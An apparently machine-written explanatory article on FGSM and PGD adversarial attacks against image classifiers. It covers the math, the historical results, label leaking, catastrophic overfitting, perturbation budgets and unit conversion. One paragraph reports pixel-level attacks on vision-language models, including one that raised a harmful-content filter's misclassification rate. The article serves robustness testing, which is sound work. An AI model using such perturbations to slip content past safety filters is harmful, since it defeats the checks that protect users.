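# FGSM and PGD adversarial attacks: definitions, perturbation budgets and their implementation in Captum

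## What an adversarial attack tries to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the classic case, an image classifier miscategorises an altered photograph that people still recognise at once. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds the alteration. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are common starting points for testing whether a classifier withstands small changes to its input. Both use the model's derivatives to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

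*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces published attacks on classifiers to 2004, before the current wave of neural networks, when researchers got e-mails past linear spam filters by editing the text. A spammer could rewrite every character if that helped, but work on neural networks added the requirement that the change be small, ideally too small to see. The attacker's goal therefore needs an exact definition.

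### From pixels to a loss

The example used here is a small image classifier from a tutorial by Captum, an open-source library for interpreting models written in PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. It sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including car, ship, frog and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so the network's input is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, written x. The output depends on x and on the network's 62,006 weights, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The classifier is weak and gets only 57% of the 505 test pictures used in the tutorial right.

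For every picture the network outputs ten raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_10. A logit can be any real number and means little alone, since only the gaps between logits affect the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

The ten softmax probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the model predicts the class with the largest probability. For one test picture of a truck, the logit for "truck" is 13.05 and its softmax probability is 0.9997.

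To train or attack the network one needs a single number for how wrong it is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

For the truck picture, the loss is about 0.0003. The tutorial's FGSM attack then changes each input value by at most 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1. The truck logit falls to −0.07 and the truck probability to 0.042, while the loss rises to 3.16.

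With ten classes, the loss alone sometimes determines whether the predicted label is correct. If the correct class has more than half the probability, no other class can beat it, so a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction. If it has less than a tenth, some other class must have more, so a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Attackers work on the loss because it varies continuously with the input and has a slope they can follow, while the label stays constant and then jumps.

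### One loss, two gradients

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers changes. Training and attacking use the same loss but change different numbers. In training, the developer holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇_θ L, has 62,006 entries here, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

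An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The derivative that matters is then the input gradient, ∇_x L, with 3,072 entries, and an attacker who wants an error moves along it to raise the loss. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. For cross-entropy the input gradient has a simple form:

∇_x L = (sum over the wrong classes j of p_j ∇_x z_j) − (1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y

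A small step along the loss gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the logits of the other classes, with each of those classes weighted by its current probability.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can also compute this gradient. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer. Training collects the derivatives for each layer's weights, but the same chain ends at the derivative with respect to x, as the diagram by Serban and colleagues shows. Computing the input gradient therefore takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

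Derivatives with respect to the input also help explain predictions. An attribution map scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a model's output. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up, a negative score means it pushed the output down, and zero means it contributed nothing. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the software as a collection of attribution algorithms. According to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, it offers both attribution maps and adversarial attacks.

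### The attacker's problem

Let δ be the change that the attacker adds to the picture, one number for each of the n = 3,072 inputs, with intensities now on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's problem is:

maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y)

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change measured by some norm (for example, the largest change to any single value), and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The condition on x + δ keeps the result a valid picture, since an intensity below black or above full brightness has no meaning.

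The budget rests on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the truck with a photograph of a ship, and "ship" would be the right answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) concedes that a norm is a narrow description of what real adversaries can do. A malware author, for instance, can change a file by any amount as long as it still does its damage. The paper defends using a norm because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. However, a model that withstands these small changes may still fail under rotations, stickers or bad weather.

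Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, place the attack inside a larger problem that also covers defence:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack. In the outer minimisation, the developer trains a robust model by looking for weights that keep the loss low even under the allowed perturbation that raises it most.

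The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) under the same two constraints to raise the probability of t. Captum's tutorial does this with "ship" as the target. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so a single figure for the difficulty of a targeted attack can mislead. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. In some applications, only one direction of misclassification matters. For example, an attacker gains little by making a harmless program look like malware.

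One can also turn the whole problem around and ask for the smallest change that works:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖

subject to: the predicted class of x + δ is wrong (or is t) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Perfect solutions to the two problems would be closely related, because an error exists within budget ε exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε. The smallest change for every test picture would therefore give the share of pictures that survive at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack covers only the chosen budget. The smallest change is zero for any picture the model already gets wrong, which is the case for 43% of the tutorial's pictures. The fixed-budget problem is easier to work with, because the attacker can use the whole budget and doesn't have to find the smallest change that would succeed. FGSM and PGD both address the fixed-budget problem.

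In practice, nobody solves either problem exactly for a network of useful size. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, because the search may have missed them. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, which is too loose to be useful if the attack is weak, while a lower bound requires a proof. Most of the trouble with FGSM and PGD results arises because a badly configured attack makes a vulnerable model look robust.

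### Attacking one's own model

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the input gradient, so the attacker must be able to read the model's weights and compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, which is more than these two attacks need. Black-box attackers can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

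Developers always have white-box access to their own models, while outsiders rarely have it to commercial ones. Meta AI (2021) presented Captum's robustness tools for developers as a way to uncover vulnerabilities. Attacks are useful for this because they search for failures directly. If a system fails on one in a billion random variations of its input, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and the system would look flawless. A search that follows the gradient is far more likely to find the failure, and if a serious search finds none, that is some evidence that random variation will not cause one either.

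Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues want the same assumption made about attacks on models, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. Hiding the weights gives little protection, since an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting examples against the original.

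It is unclear how often real attackers go to such lengths. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using any optimisation. White-box testing is therefore useful more for measuring the worst case than for predicting what criminals will do.

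### The 2013 discovery and its cost

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who showed that deep image classifiers have them. Biggio and colleagues arrived independently at a gradient-based search in the same year. Szegedy's group posed the smallest-change problem in its targeted form: given a picture x and a label l, find the smallest r, in ordinary Euclidean length, such that the network labels x + r as l and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, so they replaced it with a penalty:

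minimise over r: c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

subject to: x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets the weight given to staying close to the original picture relative to getting the wanted label, and m is the number of pixel values. If c is too large, the picture stays near the original and keeps its old label, while if c is too small, the label changes but the picture moves further than necessary. For each value of c, the group ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every variable within set limits. They then searched over c for the closest picture with the wanted label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

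For every network and every sample they tried, the group found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They made AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, label a range of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The damage came far more from the direction of the change than from its size, which is also why testing with random noise had not exposed the problem.

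The method's drawback was how much computation it needed. One L-BFGS run takes many gradient evaluations, the search over c repeats the run, and all of this starts again for each new picture or target. That hardly matters for a few dozen illustrations, but it is a serious problem when training a network on adversarial examples, because the weights change with every training step and earlier examples become outdated. Szegedy and colleagues did try such training on a small digit classifier, using a pool of adversarial examples that they kept replacing. They got the test error below 1.2%, against about 1.3% for a network of the same size trained with dropout, a standard guard against overfitting.

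A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that training on adversarial examples had been impractical because it required a computationally intensive optimisation inside the training loop, and that this was partly why nobody had experimented with it extensively. They replaced the optimisation with a single evaluation of the input gradient.

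## The fast gradient sign method

FGSM computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for zero. The formula is the exact solution to a simplified version of the attacker's problem.

### Deriving the step

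Write g for the input gradient ∇_x L(θ, x, y). For a small change δ, the loss stays close to its tangent:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g_1 δ_1 + … + g_n δ_n

The attacker can't alter the first term, so they try to make the sum as large as possible. FGSM measures δ by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one input value. The allowed changes are those with −ε ≤ δ_i ≤ ε for every i, which form a cube with sides of length 2ε.

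Inside the cube, the choice of one coordinate doesn't restrict any other, so the attacker can settle each δ_i separately. If g_i is positive, the term g_i δ_i is largest at δ_i = ε. If g_i is negative, it is largest at δ_i = −ε. Either way the coordinate goes to its limit and contributes ε|g_i|. If g_i is zero, the choice makes no difference and FGSM leaves the value alone. Adding up the coordinates gives:

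largest value of the sum = ε (|g_1| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁

Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by the budget times ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The new point x′ may contain values below 0 or above 1, and implementers usually clip these back into range. Like the budget, the range applies to each coordinate separately, so the clipped point still has the highest approximate loss of any valid image within the budget.

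AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* tries the more obvious step of adding ε times the gradient itself. On its classifier of small colour pictures, the gradients had Euclidean lengths between 0.003 and 0.000002, so the pictures hardly changed and the attack failed. Rescaling every gradient to the same Euclidean length worked much better, and the sign step worked best. However, the comparison favours the sign step, because at the same ε it has a Euclidean length of √n · ε, or about 55ε for 3,072 inputs, while the rescaled gradient step has a length of only ε.

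In the targeted form, the attacker wants a low loss for a chosen wrong class t, so the step goes down the gradient:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, t))

A targeted attack has to change both the label and the sign in the untargeted step. Changing only the sign, from plus to minus, makes the model more confident in the correct label y, and changing only the label pushes the image away from the target t. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often set t to the class with the lowest predicted probability, which they call the least likely class.

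### Three inputs and 3,072 inputs

For a linear score w·x with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), the gradient with respect to x is w itself. With a budget of ε = 0.1, an attacker who wants a higher score therefore adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The score rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is ε times the L1 norm of w, 3.5. Perturbations of the same size with random signs would change the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.23. Each random draw would have a one-in-eight chance of matching the best pattern, so knowing the gradient is only a modest advantage with three inputs.

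In a two-class logistic model with 3,072 weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) changes the score by only 0.0003 per input value. These changes all have the same sign, so they add up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the perturbation's signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would have a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. A fall of 0.96 in the score lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.47 and flips the label, whereas a fall of 0.017 lowers it to about 0.696.

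### Where one step is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case at any budget. With labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). This is a curve in x, but it rises whenever −y(w·x + b) rises, and that quantity is linear. The input gradient is always a positive number times −y·w, so its signs are the same at every x. No second gradient could improve on the first, and the worst loss in the cube is:

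log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues give a version of the formula in which y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁, which is correct only for y = +1. They tested the attack on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%.

With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model. Each wrong class's share in the cross-entropy gradient changes with its probability as the image changes, so some of the gradient's signs may flip between x and x′. In a deep network, units also switch on and off between these points, which changes the gradient further.

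### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on classifiers that included a softmax classifier, a maxout network and an RBF network. The softmax classifier is a single linear layer followed by softmax. The maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and the RBF network's units respond strongly only near particular points in the input space. The test datasets included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes.

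| Classifier | Data | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and plainly visible. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is in different units because that data was rescaled.

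The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the sign of the gradient was added, scaled by ε = 0.007 (about the smallest step in an 8-bit image), GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though it looked the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the sign pattern alone "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

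The group also trained networks on FGSM images, which it made afresh at every training step. The training loss gave equal weight to the clean and the attacked picture:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)), y)

After adversarial training, a maxout network's error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The group measured the 17.9% with the same attack it had used in training, so the result may not hold for other attacks. The network's error on clean digits averaged 0.782% over five runs, against 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. Training with random noise of ±ε instead barely helped, and the network still got 86.2% of FGSM images wrong.

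### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple step as evidence that adversarial examples arise from linearity in the model. Szegedy's group had suspected extreme non-linearity instead. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) summarises that earlier view as holding that adversarial examples sit in improbable pockets that random sampling around an image rarely reaches.

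The argument that linearity explains adversarial examples starts from the limited precision of inputs. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than that in every value. A linear classifier may not. If its n weights have average magnitude m, the sign step changes the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no input value changes by more than ε. A linear model with enough inputs can therefore have adversarial examples. The second premise is that deep networks are nearly linear because engineers choose units that are easy to train. A ReLU unit, for instance, outputs zero for negative inputs and is exactly linear for positive ones. If so, a change computed for a linear model should also fool deep networks, and FGSM does fool them.

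The group found further evidence when it varied ε along the sign direction for one digit. The logits were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which fits broad adversarial regions better than scattered pockets. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, often with the same wrong label. When a softmax classifier misclassified images made to fool a maxout network, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. The group explains this agreement by proposing that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. That is plausible, but some digits are easy for any classifier to confuse, so part of the agreement may be unrelated to linearity.

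The argument relies on the attacker's εmn growing with n, but more pixels also bring more genuine evidence, so the normal gap between the classes may grow just as fast. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Tanay and Griffin showed that one can build linear models that are not sensitive to adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not sufficient to produce them. They proposed "boundary tilting" as an alternative explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) summarizes it as the view that adversarial examples exist where the decision boundary passes close to the surface on which natural data lie but is not aligned with it. A short step off that surface then crosses the boundary.

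Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise that deep networks are linear over the distance of an FGSM step. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They computed every region that the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version passes through. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would stay in one region, but it crossed many. On MNIST, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. They accept that the argument needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%.

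This refutes the literal claim that a picture and its adversarial version share one linear region. The weaker claim is harder to refute, because a large average error can come from a gradient that changes direction or from one that only grows, and the sign step still works if the gradient only grows. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. This is a bigger problem for the view of Goodfellow's group that linearity makes networks vulnerable, because the more robust networks were also more linear.

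A later account attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. Natural pictures contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small change, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts the main evidence, an experiment in which researchers trained a model solely on adversarial examples labelled with the wrong classes that the attack had produced. The model still did well on ordinary test pictures, so the altered pixels must carry real information about those classes. This account is compatible with a modest version of the linear one, since fragile patterns would explain which directions a model is sensitive to, and the sum over thousands of inputs would explain why tiny changes in those directions can change its prediction. The 2024 paper, however, describes the cause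 as an open problem.

### Label leaking

A single FGSM step often falls well short of the worst case. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, and its error rate stayed between 63% and 69% at budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Every perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so a perfect attack would cause at least as many errors at each larger budget. The flat error rate suggests that the single step was missing adversarial examples. Repeated small steps towards the least likely class succeeded on more than 99% of images.

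Adversarial training can make the measurement error worse. When Kurakin and colleagues trained the classifier on FGSM images, its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the FGSM test must have overestimated robust accuracy.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls this fault label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a single sign step is a simple, predictable transformation, so the classifier can learn to recognise the pattern added for each class and infer the label from it. A label counts as leaked if the model classifies the picture correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it does not. Leaking disappeared with a step that ignores the true label. A network trained and tested with the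 least-likely-class step scored 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% at a budget of 8. Leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their output varies more. The 2014 adversarially trained MNIST network leaked up to 79 labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to distort its results much.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating a model with true-label FGSM and suggest using the model's predicted label instead. However, *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that true-label FGSM did more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class versions, even on adversarially trained models, so the recommended substitutes can be weaker attacks. A tester can avoid choosing by running all the versions and counting an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every one.

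Even without the leak, one-step training is not sufficient. The ImageNet network trained on examples from the one-step least-likely-class attack kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 16, but only 1.5% against the iterative version.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Four years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that one-step training could work after all, though it sometimes failed completely. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong form of PGD, which repeats small sign steps and keeps the result inside the cube. In some runs, they started the FGSM step from a random point in the cube instead of from the original picture.

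| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run about 69. In the two failed runs, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly to zero during training, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy did not reveal the failure and was highest in one of these runs. A step of 16/255, twice the budget, pushes every coordinate outside the cube, and clipping returns it to ±8/255, so the random start affects the result only through the gradient. Wong and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on changes of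 exactly ±ε never learns to handle smaller ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, disputed this. They trained with a modified ten-step PGD to test whether varied changes matter and got 50.64% accuracy, against 50.48% for the standard version. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the tangent is more accurate over a shorter distance. The random start did not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. Even at the usual budget it may only postpone the collapse, since Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, saw it move from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also gives reason to doubt that the random start is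 essential. In its experiment, training without a random start switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began, and the model recovered each time.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the collapse, which is that the FGSM step lowers the loss on a few training pictures. For those pictures, the tangent gets even the direction of the change wrong. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapsed model to one with a backdoor, which has learned to react to a planted trigger. In this comparison, the FGSM pattern is the trigger, a mechanism that resembles label leaking.

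*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM images and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer moved images in a useful direction. This is gradient masking, a state in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. A weak iterative attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, also failed to reveal the collapse, and accuracy under it appeared to rise to 86%.

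Pan also explains why further training does not restore robustness. He interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Because the loss is so flat, its gradient gives training almost no push back toward the robust weights.

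Pan's remedy adds extra terms to the training loss and resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. None of his four CIFAR-10 runs ended in a collapse, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best multi-step method in his comparison scored 50.49% but required more computation. Pan calculates that four such runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

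## The perturbation budget: norm, radius and units

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far are for a budget of 8/255. To interpret that number, the reader needs to know the norm used to measure the change and the scale of the pixel values. An attack run with the wrong norm or units still returns a robust accuracy, and the output doesn't show the mistake.

### Three norm balls

The norm ball of radius ε around an image x contains every input x + δ whose change δ has size at most ε. For an image with d input values, the three usual norms give these conditions:

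L-infinity: max(|δ_1|, …, |δ_d|) ≤ ε

L2: √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²) ≤ ε

L1: |δ_1| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε

FGSM perturbs an image within an L-infinity ball, which is a cube centered on the original image. With a radius of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The result is usually a faint texture over the whole image.

The L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, so a larger change to one value leaves less for the others. A radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the brightness range, or each of the 3,072 values to change by 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 (2.3 brightness steps). The L1 ball limits the total absolute change. A radius of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, since each has three colour values, or to move every value by about one step.

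The norm also determines which change is best for the attacker. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, the best change in the L2 ball points along the gradient g itself and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. In the L1 ball, the attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest gradient entry, unless that value reaches black or full brightness first. L1 attacks therefore tend to produce a few conspicuous dots. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, such as a list of the functions a program calls, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting the changed values (L0) instead.

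### Converting between norms

If every |δ_i| is at most ε, then δ_1² + … + δ_d² is at most dε², so the Euclidean length of δ is at most ε√d. The corners of the cube reach this length because every value there moves by exactly ε. In the other direction, no single entry of δ can be larger than the length of the whole vector. Together:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞

The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains the L2 ball of radius ε and lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of values in the input. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this outer radius is 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so at 4/255 the outer radius is about 6.09.

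FGSM produces an image at a corner of the L∞ cube unless a gradient entry is zero or clipping changes the result. At a radius of 8/255, that corner is about three and a half times as far from the original image as the usual L2 budget of 0.5 allows. The L2 ball also contains images outside the cube, such as one with a single value changed by half its range. Because neither ball contains the other, robust accuracy in one norm is a poor guide to robust accuracy in the other. A model that withstands every change in the cube of radius 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the 0.5 budget.

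The factor √d also means that an L2 budget doesn't carry over between image sizes. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of a brightness step in a 224 by 224 image and by 2.3 steps in a CIFAR-10 image.

### The customary budgets

| Dataset | Norm | Budget on a 0–1 scale | Largest change to one value, in brightness steps | Greatest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
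| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 |

Mądry and colleagues established the standard L-infinity budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training and testing their networks with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on the 0–255 scale on CIFAR-10. They presented the L-infinity ball as a natural notion that others had already studied, and called for fuller measures of visual similarity. Their MNIST radius is close to the 0.25 used by Goodfellow and colleagues.

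*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, takes its thresholds from earlier literature and describes them as chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. The L2 budget of 0.5 and the ImageNet budget of 4/255 seem to have become standard through similar reuse, without anyone first testing them on human viewers.

Recent papers often use several budgets. *SDM* (2026) tests its new attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at L-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 24/255 and L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3.0. The usual values are near the bottom of both ranges.

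Research on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, has no single customary budget. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two such models at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255, 128/255 and 255/255. Among the earlier attacks they review, one group manipulated captions with a budget of 1/255, and another used budgets from 1/255 to 64/255 to make a model write chosen text. When Meta's developers tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter for harmful content, at 8/255, its misclassification rate for harmful content rose from 21% to 70%. These attacks also had different goals, and a budget large enough to make an answer wrong may be too small to make the model write a chosen answer.

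### Pixel units and normalised units

Image files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1, and many models then expect input normalisation, which subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ for each colour channel:

u = (x − μ) / σ

Adding δ to a pixel value x changes the normalised value u = (x − μ)/σ by δ/σ, because the mean cancels. A budget of ε in pixel units therefore becomes ε/σ in normalised data, where σ is the channel's standard deviation. The usual ImageNet constants for red, green and blue are means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

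| Channel | 4/255 in normalised units | Pixel budget if ε = 0.07 in normalised units | Pixel budget if ε = 4/255 goes in unconverted | Valid range after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.0685 | 4.09/255 | 0.92/255 | −2.12 to 2.25 |
| Green | 0.0700 | 4.00/255 | 0.90/255 | −2.04 to 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.0697 | 4.02/255 | 0.90/255 | −1.80 to 2.64 |

A single radius in normalised units gives the channels different budgets in pixel units. On ImageNet these budgets differ by only about 2%, which will rarely matter. Forgetting to convert the radius from pixel to normalised units matters far more, because the attack then has less than a quarter of the intended budget and the model looks more robust than it is. Under the L2 norm, a ball in normalised units is a slightly stretched ellipsoid in pixel units.

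The same problem affects comparisons between papers. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 data that had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so their budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Raw CIFAR-10 pixels on a 0–1 scale have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. The budget of 0.15 in Captum's tutorial corresponds to 0.075 on the 0–1 scale, or about 19/255, because the tutorial's scale is twice as wide.

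The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. The attack then receives an image with values from 0 to 1, and ε has the same meaning in every channel. Backpropagation through this layer divides each gradient entry by its channel's σ. The valid range is also 0 to 1 in every channel, whereas clipping already normalised data to that range would raise every pixel below the channel mean to the mean.

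### Valid range and rounding

The limits on valid intensities cut off part of the cube. For an input value x_i, the allowed interval is:

max(0, x_i − ε) ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ min(1, x_i + ε)

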